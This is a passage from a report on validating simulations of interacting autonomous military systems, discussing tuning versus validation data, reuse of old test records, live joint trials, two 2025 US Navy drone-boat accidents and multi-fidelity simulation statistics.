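| Defending systems lost per minute | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Attacking systems lost per minute | 18.0 | 13.7 |
| Defenders' shots per minute | 73 | 122 |
| Attackers' shots per minute | 89 | 78 |
| Defenders' total shots | 420 | 391 |
| Attackers' total shots | 365 | 830 |

With the training centre's inputs, the defenders still did better than the attackers, but by a smaller margin. The change was largest when the attackers had reinforcements, the defenders fought from fixed positions and neither side could see far. There, the defenders destroyed nearly 11 attacking systems for each one they lost with the standard inputs, but only about 3 with the training centre's. An army choosing a new tank from the standard results could badly underestimate its opponent.

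These runs show that the inputs affect the results, but not that the new results are closer to real combat, because Cady did not compare either set with the outcome of a real battle or exercise. He also changed all the measures at once, so the runs do not show which one affected the results. A stronger test would take the measures from some exercises, simulate other exercises in JCATS, and compare the simulated losses with the recorded ones.

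The crews were human, and an AI-controlled turret might fire at quite a different rate, but the method could work for AI systems. An analyst could use the logs of two munitions to measure how often they disagree, how long they take to look again and how far apart they fly, and put those figures into the simulation instead of guesses.

### Keeping tuning data apart from validation data

Modellers often tune, or calibrate, a simulation by adjusting it until it agrees with a record. This is a sensible way to set values that nobody can measure directly. But they can't then use the same record to validate the simulation, because they have already made the two agree.

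In the Bay of Biscay simulation, for example, Champagne and Hill tried different numbers of aircraft until the simulated flying hours were close to the real ones, and later included flying hours among the measures they tested. A pass on that measure shows mainly that the tuning worked. Different numbers of aircraft can evidently match the same flying hours, since Champagne and Hill settled on 15 for the first period, while Heath and Hill, who rebuilt that part of the simulation, used 19.

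The comparison of kills may have a similar flaw. In the first period, the Allies killed three U-boats in 135 sightings, or 2.2 per cent, and the simulated aircraft had a 2 per cent chance of a kill. If the modellers took the 2 per cent figure from the same six months, their test of kills adds very little to their test of sightings.

The earlier example of two vehicles keeping their distance, with recorded spacing errors of 10, −8 and 6.4 metres, shows a better approach. An analyst can infer from the first two numbers that the error is multiplied by −0.8 at each step, then predict 6.4 for the third. The match is evidence for the rule because the analyst did not use the third number to derive it. Choosing a separate multiplier for each step would also match all three numbers, but it would give no basis for predicting a fourth.

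According to Cady, Trevor Dupuy built a model of combat from Second World War battles and tested its predictions on the Arab-Israeli wars of the 1970s. Researchers reconstructing the battle of 73 Easting, by contrast, had to force their simulation to follow the real battle. Their reconstruction is useful for exploring what might have happened if the sky had been clear, but its agreement with the battle is no evidence that the simulation could have predicted it.

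To test a simulation of interacting systems, it is better to hold back whole flights from tuning than individual seconds. Successive seconds of one flight are so alike that tuning on the odd seconds and testing on the even ones would prove almost nothing. If the simulation has to predict new combinations of systems, the analyst should hold back whole combinations, for example by tuning on flights of drone A with B and A with C, then testing on B with C.

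The held-back data can also be used for only one test. If the simulation fails and the analyst adjusts it until it passes, those flights have become tuning data too, and the next version needs new ones. This is difficult when there are only a few joint flights, and an analyst will be tempted to use all of them for tuning. An analyst who does so should report that the simulation has been fitted to the flights but not yet validated.

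### Checks before reusing a record for an AI system

An old record describes the system that produced it under the conditions at the time. Before using the record as a referent for a current AI system, an analyst should check at least six things.

The first is the software version of every system involved, not only the one under study. A new version of a classifier may misclassify different vehicles even if its overall accuracy is the same, and a small change to one maker's message format may alter how a partner system reacts. Records can go out of date quickly when technology changes, as they did in the Bay of Biscay. The Allies killed a U-boat in 2.2 per cent of sightings in the first period and in 10 per cent in the second. An analyst who applied the earlier rate to the later sightings would have predicted 7 kills instead of the actual 32. Records of AI systems may go out of date faster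 still, because developers can change software far more often than the Allies could refit their aircraft.

Sensors need the same check, because a new camera gives a munition's software different images even if the code is unchanged. Dirt, ageing and a different mounting angle can also change the images. If the raw images from the old test are still available, engineers can sometimes degrade or convert them to resemble the new camera's, but they cannot recover detail that the old camera never captured.

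Rules of engagement, which set out when a force may fire, can change how a system behaves even if the system itself stays the same. If an operator had to approve every attack in the old tests, the records provide little evidence of what two munitions will do when jamming cuts them off. Test ranges also impose restrictions. Cady notes that, because jamming interferes with civilian radio, units at the National Training Center practised it far less than they would need to in combat.

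The opponent in an exercise is usually an imitation. The training centre's "T-80" tanks were vehicles that the Army had altered to look Russian, with American crews. The Army had also adjusted the laser system's hit and kill probabilities to match what it expected of a real T-80. A modeller who takes the T-80's performance from these records is therefore partly reusing the Army's own assumptions. Records of combat against real opponents can also be misleading. The Iraqis at 73 Easting had older equipment and poor training, and a better army might have fought very differently.

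The analyst then has to check what the old test logged. At the time of Cady's study, the training centre's trackers reported a vehicle's position only after it had moved 25 metres, or after ten minutes. That is adequate for measuring a company's speed but too coarse for working out how two vehicles correct a 20-metre gap. The system could track fewer than half of the vehicles in an exercise, and it sometimes lost data when activity was heaviest, which is when most interactions happen. For AI systems, the log also has to include the record of perceptions and decisions that Sparrow and colleagues called for, and the time of every message sent and received. Without a record of the messages, an analyst could not tell whether a munition turned away because of something it saw or something its partner reported.

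Some logs will also be missing because of how the engagement ended. A loitering munition that attacks destroys its own memory, and if jamming has cut its radio link, nobody receives a copy. Testers recover only the munitions that aborted or missed. An analyst who used only the recovered logs would greatly overestimate how often the munitions abort.

Finally, the analyst needs to know whether other autonomous systems were present when the data were recorded. Records of a system operating alone can miss behaviour that only another system triggers. Records of a drone flying with crewed aircraft are not much better, because a pilot who sees the drone do something odd will probably give it more room, and another drone may not.

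A record can fail one of these checks and still be useful for another purpose. Flight logs from before a software update remain good evidence of battery life and turning circle if the airframe is the same.

The checks are possible only if someone recorded the details. Heath and Hill chose the Bay of Biscay simulation partly because its documentation was unusually full, yet they still had to guess some of the sensor data and parts of the U-boats' behaviour. For example, U-boats were described as diving when they detected an aircraft and resurfacing at night, but it was unclear what they should do if it was already night. Armed forces that pool their test data could prevent some of this guesswork by storing the software versions, settings and rules with every record. They should also make the records searchable by combination of systems, because if each log is filed under one manufacturer's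 product, an analyst may never discover that two products flew together.

### How much weight to give old runs

After these checks, the analyst will often have a few recent runs that clearly apply and many older ones that may apply in part. One compromise between using the older runs in full and discarding them is to count each as a fraction of a recent run. This keeps information that was expensive to collect while making some allowance for changes since then.

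Suppose a pair of munitions failed in 2 of 40 runs before a software update and in 2 of 10 runs after it. Before looking at any data, the analyst treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The estimated failure rate after *n* runs with *f* failures is then

(*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If each old run has a weight of *w*, the 40 old runs count as 40*w* runs with 2*w* failures. Adding the new runs gives

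(2 + 2*w* + 1) / (10 + 40*w* + 2) = (3 + 2*w*) / (12 + 40*w*).

| Weight of an old run | Calculation | Estimated failure rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (counts fully) | 5 / 52 | 9.6% | 4 points |
| 0.25 | 3.5 / 22 | 15.9% | 8 points |
| 0 (ignored) | 3 / 12 | 25.0% | 12 points |

The same 50 runs therefore give an estimate of about 10, 16 or 25 per cent, depending on a number the analyst chose. The smaller standard deviation in the first row is correct only if the update changed nothing that matters, so it is not a reason to prefer that row.

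The runs can't settle the choice, because the update may have quadrupled the munitions' failure rate or had no effect. The munitions failed in two of the 40 runs before the update (5 per cent) and two of the ten after it (20 per cent). If four failures fell at random among 50 runs, at least two would fall among the last ten about 17 per cent of the time.

Engineers have to justify the weight with other evidence, mainly a list of what changed. They can also feed the images and messages from the old runs into the new software and count how often it makes the same decision. If it nearly always does, a high weight is easier to defend. The comparison is valid only up to the first different decision in each run, because the partner would have reacted to that decision, so the rest of the recording no longer applies.

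The maker and the office buying the munitions both have an interest in a low failure rate, and here a higher weight lowers the estimate. They should supply the list of changes, but an independent tester should set the weight, preferably before anyone sees the new results. Otherwise it is too easy to justify whichever weight gives the desired answer.

The force can also work out which weight would change the decision. If it will accept an estimated failure rate of no more than 15 per cent, setting the formula equal to 0.15 gives *w* = 0.3. The experts then need only decide whether an old run is worth more or less than three-tenths of a new one, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure. If they can't agree even on that, the force needs more new runs.

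A low weight reduces the influence of old data but does not correct them. If the update made the munitions worse, the old runs will lower the estimated failure rate at any weight above zero. A single weight for a whole run can also be too crude. The old runs might get full weight for engine failures, because the engine is the same, and half weight for misidentified vehicles, because the classifier has changed a little. If a munition flew alone in all of them, they should get no weight for failures caused by disagreement between two munitions.

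## Live joint tests and exercises

A force eventually has to fly two makers' munitions together to learn how they behave when they disagree. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) expected that programmes might have usable old data on their own systems but would probably have none on those systems operating alongside others. Joint tests include real message delays and losses. Two cameras view the same vehicle through the same haze, so testers can count how often they disagree instead of guessing. Each maker's software also responds to the other's actual behaviour, including behaviour that neither maker knew to simulate.

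### Underwater vehicles at Talisman Sabre 2025

Talisman Sabre is a large exercise that the United States and Australia hold every two years. *Use of Simulation to train AI for swarm based underwater behavior* (Drewes, Choroszucha and Cruz, 2025) describes the preparation of four small underwater vehicles for the 2025 exercise. The vehicles had to patrol together, detect an intruding vehicle and follow it. Two of the three authors work for the suppliers, SAIC and Vatn Systems, but the paper gives a fairly frank account of what went wrong.

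Underwater communication is difficult, so the team gave the vehicles "plays", as in American football. Each vehicle is programmed with every vehicle's part, so once one of them calls a play, they need few further messages. In one play, a vehicle leaves to chase the intruder and the other three close the gap.

The team ran about 20,000 simulations in AFSIM to decide which vehicle should chase an intruder. A formula scored each vehicle on its distance to the intruder, its angle of approach and the effort the others would need to re-form, then chose the vehicle with the lowest total. The team then trained a neural network to make the same choice, and it agreed with the formula in 99.55 per cent of held-back cases on one version of the data and 97.73 per cent on another. Machine-learning engineers call this "validation accuracy", but it measures only how closely the network matches the formula.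 It doesn't validate the simulation, because the formula could choose the wrong vehicle in a real sea even if the network matched it perfectly.

The simulated sea was also much simpler than the real one. The AFSIM runs left out currents and errors in heading and position. The team then tried the plays on a digital twin, Vatn's simulation of its vehicle, in which every message arrived and the sonar gave only generic output. They also rehearsed the plays on small ground robots that used laser sensors instead of sonar.

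In the water, messages arrived late and some plays failed. One vehicle would detect the intruder and assign another to follow it, but the intruder was out of range by the time the second vehicle received the assignment. The team rewrote the plays to use fewer messages and to predict where the intruder would go.

Drewes and colleagues mention low data rates and vehicles transmitting over one another, which are more likely causes of the delay than the speed of sound in water, which they stress. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second and the vehicles were 5 to 20 metres apart, so a message needed at most about 13 milliseconds to reach a neighbour. A delay of a few seconds could easily ruin a play, because the sonar had a range of 50 metres and an intruder 40 metres away, receding at 2 metres per second, would leave that range in five seconds.

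The digital twin could not have predicted this failure because it could not delay or lose messages. An analyst could have added a delay and a loss rate and varied both, which Drewes and colleagues describe as a basic approximation for early testing. The live runs showed that this was necessary and provided realistic values for both.

The team estimated that its preparation had cut testing time in the water by more than half, and it finished integration and testing in under six weeks. The paper does not give the number of live runs or report whether the vehicles met the 70 per cent target for detection and tracking. All four vehicles were the same model and used the same playbook, so the trial did not test how independently built systems react to one another.

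### Predicting the test before running it

The team used the live results to update its simulations and plays, but the paper does not report testing any new predictions in a later run. Without such a test, it is hard to know whether the revised simulations are more accurate in general or only fit the runs used to revise them.

Model–test–model is a cycle that can answer this. For a group of AI systems, it would go as follows.

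1. The analysts decide which results to compare and how large a gap the intended use can tolerate.
2. They set up the planned test in the simulation and run it many times to find the range of results to expect.
3. They freeze that version of the simulation and give the dated prediction to someone outside the team.
4. The testers run the live event and record the actual conditions as well as the results.
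5. The analysts rerun the frozen version under those conditions and compare it with the live results.
6. They revise the simulation to correct its errors.
7. They use the revised version to predict a different event, and return to step 3.

In step 5, the analysts may change only conditions that somebody measured. If they had planned for a wind of 5 metres per second and it blew at 12, they may enter 12, but adjusting a classifier's error rate until the simulation gives the right answer is tuning.

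The comparison in step 5 is validation evidence for the frozen version. Once analysts use the event to revise the simulation, the event becomes tuning data for the revised version. Modellers have traditionally been less strict, adjusting a simulation's inputs after a field test until it reproduced the test, then offering the match as grounds for accreditation.

In the earlier spacing example, suppose the army believes that *k* is 0.9 and predicts errors of 10, −8 and 6.4 metres for a matching pair. In the live test, the error goes from 10 to −14 metres, contradicting the prediction, and the testers stop the vehicles. The analysts work out that *k* must be 1.2. The revised simulation then reproduces the test perfectly, because they calculated *k* from that test.

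For the next event, they pair the vehicle with one from another maker that has a *k* of 0.7. The multiplier is 1 − 1.2 − 0.7 = −0.9, so they predict errors of 10, −9, 8.1 and −7.3 metres. A close match would be good evidence that the simulation can predict how the vehicle behaves with a new partner, which planners need to know. Repeating the first test would show only whether its result was repeatable.

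### Two accidents with drone boats

In 2025, the US Navy had two accidents while testing uncrewed boats in California. Officials have confirmed the first, but the evidence for the second comes from news reports and a video.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a harbour when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that the uncrewed boat had received an "inadvertent command". The support boat's captain went into the water but declined medical attention.

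Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The uncrewed boat, a 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) made by BlackSea Technologies, was running autonomy software from L3Harris. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally removed the lock on its autonomous mode. In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres from all other objects, but it was still tied to the towboat, presumably by a much shorter line. It sped up and slowed down, swung from side to side in front of the towboat, and later turned back towards it. The 80-metre rule may explain why the boat tried to move away, but according to the book, it is still unclear why it turned back.

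Neither account mentions a simulation that predicted the accident. An ordinary simulation probably would not have, because the plan was to keep the autonomy software off until the boats were well out to sea, so an analyst had little reason to simulate a towed boat with the software on. But the analyst could have asked what the boat would do if it couldn't get 80 metres away from something, since the same problem could arise in a narrow channel or a crowded anchorage.

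The second accident, in July, involved boats from two rival makers, BlackSea and Saronic. Reuters reported that one boat stalled and the other struck its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Two sources verified a video of the collision for Reuters. The Navy and both makers declined to comment. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat hit a wave just before the collision and seemed to continue on its course afterwards. An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between onboard systems and external autonomy software.

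The collision may have been emergent, or it may have come from a fault in one boat. If the moving boat could not detect a stationary object ahead, testers could have found the fault with one boat and an anchored hulk. If it detected the other boat but predicted that it would move out of the way, the failure depended on how the two boats interacted. Reuters does not report what either boat detected and mentions no simulation of the test.

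Both types of boat have since been used in more demanding operations. According to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026), US forces attacked an Iranian naval base with three of Saronic's Corsair boats, and a GARC took part in sinking an old warship off Hawaii. The article does not describe the two types working together in either operation, so these successes provide little evidence that they can do so.

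### Recording enough to replay an event

Investigators would need a record from inside the moving boat to find out which explanation of the July collision is right. Porter and colleagues recommend giving every such system a built-in infrastructure for recording data, or BIRD. The system records its inputs, actions and internal processing, and a secure pipeline collects, stores and distributes the records. They suggest recording nearly everything early in testing and less later, while keeping the ability to restore channels after an accident.

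Human observers cannot do this job because they cannot see the software's internal processing and may describe two situations as the same when the software received quite different inputs.

Replaying an event in simulation also requires matching records from all the systems involved.

| What to record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Software version, settings and current mode | To load the same software in the same state |
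| Position, speed, heading and remaining battery | To start the simulation from the same situation |
| Raw sensor data | To check whether the software makes the same decision from the same input |
| What the system perceived and which action it chose | To find the step at which a mistake began |
| Every message, with the times of sending and receipt | To reproduce delays and losses |
| Weather, jamming, operators' commands and safety interventions | To separate outside causes from the systems' own behaviour |

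Every system must timestamp its logs against a shared, accurate clock. If the receiving partner's clock is two seconds slow, a message sent at 10.0 seconds and received at 10.5 will appear to have arrived at 8.5, before it was sent. If the clock is two seconds fast, the same harmless half-second delay will look like a serious delay of 2.5 seconds.

Analysts can then start the simulation from the recorded situation and run it many times. If 1,000 runs of the July test never produced a collision, the simulation would probably lack whatever caused the real one. If three runs did, it would at least contain one possible cause, and analysts could check whether the simulated boats made the same decisions before impact as the real ones.

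These logs are also a security risk. Porter and colleagues warn that an enemy who could read them might partly reconstruct how the system works, and one who could alter them might corrupt later training and testing. Makers may also refuse to share them. Porter and colleagues report that ownership claims had already prevented testers from seeing how several systems worked, and they want the Pentagon to secure rights to the decision software and its data.

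### Safety measures and graded autonomy

Some interactions are too dangerous to provoke without safeguards. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a US Air Force handbook, recommends several. In run-time assurance, separate safety software takes control if the aircraft breaks a set limit. Testers can also run the autonomy software on a surrogate platform instead of the intended aircraft, or have a real aircraft avoid a simulated one.

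DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested AI pilots in live flight through its Air Combat Evolution programme. From late 2022, AI pilots trained in simulation flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. In 2023 they fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board the X-62A. The programme's manager reported some differences from the simulated results but no major problems. Only one of the two aircraft had an AI pilot, so the dogfights could not test how AI pilots from different makers would react to each other.

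Safeguards can also hide the interaction that testers want to study. Suppose safety software stops the two spacing vehicles whenever the gap falls below 8 metres. With a *k* of 1.2, the gap goes from 30 metres to 6 in one step, and the software stops them. Testers who discard the run as spoiled will miss the problem, even though the logged errors of 10 and −14 metres are enough to show that the vehicles would have collided. Testers should therefore count a safety intervention as a result.

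Using friendly forces as stand-in enemies can make test results ambiguous. Porter and colleagues imagine an autonomous fighter that takes no action against F-35s playing the enemy. The fighter may have malfunctioned, or it may have correctly recognised the F-35s as friendly. If the fighter's design allows, testers can change the label that its perception software passes on, so that it treats an F-35 as hostile. They can then test its tactics, but not its ability to recognise a real enemy.

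Porter and colleagues propose graded autonomy with limited capability fielding for systems that are too dangerous to test fully and too hard to simulate credibly. They compare this approach to the training of junior doctors, who begin with low-risk tasks under supervision and earn more freedom as they show competence. An autonomous fighter might first enter service only for reconnaissance, while recording what it would have done if allowed to jam enemy equipment. If the recorded decisions were good enough, it could begin jamming, with a human approving each use.

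This could produce a lot of realistic data at little extra risk. The recorded decisions are evidence of what each system would do next, but not of how the others would respond, because an action that is only recorded has no effect on them. For example, if a fighter had actually jammed a radar, it might also have cut off a friendly drone, and the drone might have turned back into the fighter's path.

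### How many live trials are enough

Suppose a pair of munitions completes *n* independent trials without a harmful interaction. If the true rate of harm per trial is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the trials leave open at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Trials without harm | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence |
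|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If 20 trials produce no harmful interactions, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the rate of harm is still about one attack in seven. One harmful interaction in the 20 would raise that limit to about 22 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent at the same confidence level would then take 473 trials in all, with no further harmful interactions.

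Testing each of the 45 pairs of ten drone types 299 times would take 13,455 trials. At ten trials a day, this would take more than three and a half years, without testing any groups of three. Each maker's product is in nine pairs, so a software update from one maker could make 2,691 trials out of date. Similarly, Porter and colleagues advised the Pentagon against pursuing systems that keep learning in the field, because they would need continuous testing.

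The trials also have to be independent, but trials on the same day share weather, crews and equipment faults. Suppose testers fly five trials on each of four days, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.5. By a standard approximation, the 20 trials carry as much information as 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 7, independent ones. This raises the limit from 14 per cent to about 36 per cent.

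A force can therefore seldom prove by live trials alone that a harmful interaction is rare. Live trials are better at exposing a wrong prediction. Suppose a simulation predicts that the two munitions will stall in 90 per cent of trials when messages arrive 1.5 seconds late. If that is right, the chance of two or fewer stalls in five live trials is less than 1 per cent, so that result would be strong evidence against the simulation. Five stalls out of five would support the prediction, but would also be consistent with any rate above 55 per cent.

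Testers should therefore start with conditions in which the simulation predicts frequent failures, or in which two candidate simulations disagree. Estimates of rare failures will still have to come from the simulation. Accurate predictions where failures are common make those estimates more credible but do not prove them.

### Choosing the systems and organising the tests

Porter and colleagues suggest using network analysis to choose which systems to test together. Each system is a point, and each possible interaction is a link. Experts label each link with how likely the interaction is, how much it matters to the mission and how rigidly the systems respond. Testers can give lower priority to links that pass through a human operator, because people adapt to odd behaviour. Porter and colleagues expect testing pairs alone will not be enough, because one pair's reaction can set off a third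 system.

Someone has to arrange the tests, and the systems may belong to different services. If an Air Force drone makes an Army drone misbehave, each service will want the other to fix it. In the 2025 report that introduced the two munitions, CNAS argued that programmes that expect their systems to share a battlefield should work together from early development, and that testing authorities should coordinate their policies. It also called for behavioural standards, which would cover what machines do around one another, much like the common procedures that human crews follow. For two boats, such a standard might set a minimum distance and specify which one gives way. Existing standards mostly cover how machines exchange data.

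CNAS also wants testers to use common simulation tools alongside live tests and experiments. If every maker develops its product against the same simulated partners, the products are more likely to be compatible, even if the makers never meet. This seems right, but an error in a shared tool can affect every product developed with it. If the simulation delivered every message on time, as Vatn's digital twin did, several makers could build products that failed when messages were late. Regular live tests would help expose such an error.

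Porter and colleagues favour one joint organisation for most testing of emergent behaviour. If each programme did its own, the teams for drone A and drone B would both test how the two drones interact. A central body could also bring together the few people with the right skills and arrange their clearances for secret programmes only once. In May 2020, Porter and colleagues thought the problems of testing for emergent behaviour were probably more than five years away, and the two makers' boats collided in July 2025. They also expected solutions to take a long time to prepare.

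A full-scale exercise for each new system would be far too expensive. Porter and colleagues propose a regular joint exercise for all sufficiently mature systems, including those already in service, because a new system can change how older ones behave. Troops could train with the systems at the same time, which would spread the cost. The Navy's autonomous boats cost up to a few million dollars each, according to Reuters, so testers have good reason to use surrogates when a collision is likely.

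Exercises also vary in how much freedom they allow. In a demonstration, the participants usually plan to show that something works. MarineLink's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* (2026) gives the suppliers' account of a demonstration off California in October 2026. Engineers took less than 48 hours to integrate, test and demonstrate one company's uncrewed boat with another's underwater vehicles. The boat launched several of the vehicles, which made repeated successful mock attacks. This is good evidence that the two products can work together in a planned task, but it does not show how often they would fail in an unplanned one. To learn about unplanned interactions, organisers have to let the systems interact without a script, within safety limits.

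Porter and colleagues accept that their exercise would be mainly observational. The systems would encounter each other as events unfolded, and analysts would check afterwards whether the simulation produced the same behaviour. With so many things changing at once, the cause of an odd result would be nearly impossible to isolate, so testers would follow up with smaller, controlled tests.

Analysts who know the outcome of an exercise might adjust the simulation, perhaps without meaning to, until it matches. To prevent this, the organisers can freeze the simulation before the exercise. Afterwards, someone outside the modelling team picks a set of encounters by a rule agreed in advance, such as every occasion when two makers' systems came within 200 metres of each other. The modellers receive the starting positions, software versions and weather for each encounter, but not what happened next.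 Their predictions then test the simulation as well as predictions made before the exercise would.

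## Combining low-fidelity and high-fidelity simulation

Estimates of rare failures have to come mostly from simulation. But a simulation detailed enough to run both makers' software might take an hour to simulate one encounter between the two munitions, while a crude one might take a second. At those speeds, one computer could run about 600,000 crude encounters or 168 detailed ones in a week. Analysts therefore search widely with the crude simulation and use the detailed one to check and correct it.

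### Levels of fidelity

The crudest simulations treat each vehicle as a moving point that follows a simple rule, as in the earlier spacing example. Analysts can run millions of cases and check some by hand.

Engagement models add flight limits, sensors, weapons and tactics. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes an open-source engagement model for air combat beyond visual range, with models of the F-15, F-16, F/A-18 and F-22. Users can run it in Python or in a faster C++ version. The AI agent chooses only when to fire and what heading, altitude and speed to fly, and a separate controller for each aircraft type works out how to reach them. One agent can therefore learn to fight in several aircraft, but a real aircraft's flight software may not respond as these controllers do.

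A more detailed simulation runs the vehicle's own software. *Tailoring the Digital Twin for Autonomous Systems Development and Testing* (Bergin, Carden and colleagues, 2023) describes one for US Army supply trucks that drive themselves behind a crewed leader. The trucks' actual driving software ran in a laboratory, where it received simulated GPS and lidar data (lidar measures distances with laser pulses). Its commands moved a virtual truck around a digital copy of a test track. The team imitated the electronics that operate the truck's controls, because detailed real-time models of them are expensive to build.

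To include those controls, the team put a real truck on a treadmill for military vehicles. In December 2021, a person drove a virtual lead vehicle around a digital track while the real truck followed on the treadmill, with its own sensors turned off and replaced by simulated signals. When the team put a virtual deer in the road, the real truck stopped.

| Level | What it includes for the two munitions | What analysts gain | What it usually leaves out |
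|---|---|---|---|
| Moving points | Position, speed and a simple rule | Millions of runs, easy to check | Sensors, messages and the makers' software |
| Engagement model | Flight limits, chances of detection, imitated decisions | Thousands of tactical variations | Decisions the analyst did not think to imitate |
| Makers' software with detailed physics | The real decision software, simulated images and radio | Real responses to a partner's messages | Faults in the real computers, cameras and radios |
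| Hardware in the loop | The onboard computer and perhaps other equipment | Real processing delays and some equipment faults | Natural surroundings and, because of cost, large groups |

Detailed simulation is slower than simpler simulation, but it can be much faster than live testing. Bergin and colleagues cite a study of an earlier system, which estimated that 2.5 hours of virtual testing would have revealed what took eight to ten weeks to find on a live track, at a fiftieth of the cost. They still expect to need live tests. Some detailed simulations can also create conditions that a test range cannot. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reports that testers completed the last 42 per cent of the F-35 fighter's required mission trials in the Joint Simulation Environment, which provided denser and more modern threats than open-air ranges could.

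### Effects-based and physics-based models

An effects-based model reproduces observed results, while a physics-based model calculates results from physical laws. If trials show that the munitions' radio link works up to 10 km, an effects-based model cuts the link at 10 km. A physics-based model calculates the received power, which in open air falls with the square of the distance. Unlike the effects-based model, it can therefore predict that doubling the transmitter's power would extend the range to about 14 km.

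The effects-based model is quicker, and it automatically includes influences that a physicist might forget, such as a badly placed antenna. But it is reliable only under conditions like those of the trials, which is why Werner's 2023 argument for predicting untested conditions from a few live tests relied on physics.

A simulation of the munitions needs both physics-based and effects-based models. Physical laws govern flight and radio range but not the classifier's errors, so analysts must fit an error rate to test results or run the classifier itself. Either kind of model can be simple or detailed. For example, a physics-based model can be a one-line drag formula, and an effects-based model can be a neural network fitted to millions of measurements.

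### From a wide search to a few live tests

The search usually starts with an engagement model. Suppose analysts run 10,000 situations with different distances, terrain and batteries, and 200 end in a stall or an attack on a friendly vehicle. To find rare extremes, they could use an adaptive search such as LANTERN. They then rerun selected situations with the makers' software.

Both levels have to simulate the same situation, which is harder than it seems. *Autonomous and Composable M&S System of Systems* (Mittal, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar progression from general-purpose agent models through military simulators to a fielded system. It points out that existing standards let simulators exchange data but do not ensure that their models are compatible. For example, "detected" might mean in one model that a munition has sensed an object, and in another that it has identified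 a tank.

Repeating only the 200 failures would not reveal any that the low-fidelity model missed. Suppose the analysts instead repeat 50 randomly chosen failures and 50 randomly chosen situations in which the model recorded no failure.

| Cheap model's result | Situations | Repeated in detail | Failures in the detailed runs | Estimated failures in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 200 | 50 | 40 | 160 |
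| Safe | 9,800 | 50 | 1 | 196 |

The estimated total is 356 failures, more than half of them in situations that the low-fidelity model classed as safe. Analysts who reran only the other situations in the high-fidelity simulation would have reported 160. The estimate for the "safe" situations is very uncertain because it rests on one failure in 50 runs. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 5 to 1,040 failures among the 9,800 situations. Most of the next high-fidelity runs should therefore go to "safe" situations.

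To find out why the low-fidelity model was wrong, the analysts can next rerun the missed failure in the high-fidelity simulation and simplify one thing at a time, first delivering messages instantly, then giving the camera perfect vision. If the failure disappears when messages are instant, the low-fidelity model needs a message delay. Multiplying the model's failure count by 1.78 would also give the right total, but it would not show planners which situations to avoid. After correcting the model, the analysts search for failures again and check it against high-fidelity runs that they did not use for the correction.

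They can then choose live tests, starting where the two levels still disagree, and feed the results into the model–test–model cycle.

### Combining paired runs

Analysts can also use the cheap model to get a more precise average from a few expensive runs. Suppose they want to know how long the munitions take to attack or abort. They run *N* situations on the cheap model, pick *n* of them at random, and repeat those on the expensive one. The estimate is

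*E* + *b*(*D* − *C*),

where *E* is the expensive model's average over the *n* situations, *C* is the cheap model's average over the same *n*, and *D* is the cheap model's average over all *N*. The slope *b* is how much the expensive result typically changes when the cheap result changes by one second. Statisticians call this method a control variate.

Suppose 10,000 low-fidelity runs average 42 seconds. In the 50 paired situations, the low-fidelity model averages 45 seconds and the high-fidelity model 52. The 50 situations were evidently slower than usual, by 3 seconds on the low-fidelity model. With a slope of 0.9, the estimated high-fidelity average is 52 + 0.9 × (42 − 45) = 49.3 seconds.

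How much this helps depends on *r*, the correlation between the two models' results across situations. With the best slope, which is *r* times the ratio of the expensive results' standard deviation to the cheap results', the correction multiplies the variance of the estimated average by

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)*r*².

The low-fidelity model accounts for a share *r*² of the variation in the high-fidelity results. The correction cannot remove all of that share, because the low-fidelity average over *N* runs has its own sampling error, and the factor 1 − *n*/*N* adjusts for this. Dividing *n* by the whole expression gives the number of high-fidelity runs that would be equally precise without low-fidelity runs. The table uses *n* = 50, *N* = 10,000 and an assumed standard deviation of 20 seconds for the high-fidelity results.

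| Correlation | 50 expensive runs are worth about | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2.8 seconds |
| 0.3 | 55 | 2.7 seconds |
| 0.6 | 78 | 2.3 seconds |
| 0.9 | 258 | 1.2 seconds |

If each high-fidelity run takes an hour, a correlation of 0.9 between the two models makes 50 high-fidelity runs equivalent to 258, which saves 208 hours in return for less than three hours of low-fidelity runs. Even an unlimited number of low-fidelity runs would raise the 258 only to 263. A better low-fidelity model would help much more, since a correlation of 0.95 would make the 50 runs equivalent to about 490. The low-fidelity model does not have to be right on average, because it can be 7 seconds too fast everywhere and still have a correlation of 1 with the high-fidelity model.

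The formula assumes that analysts drew the paired situations at random from the 10,000. If they chose the most alarming ones, the estimate would be wrong unless they weighted each group by its size, as the failure estimates above do. They also have to estimate *r* from the same 50 pairs. With that many pairs, a measured correlation of 0.9 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.94, so the 50 runs could be equivalent to anywhere from about 160 to about 430 runs.

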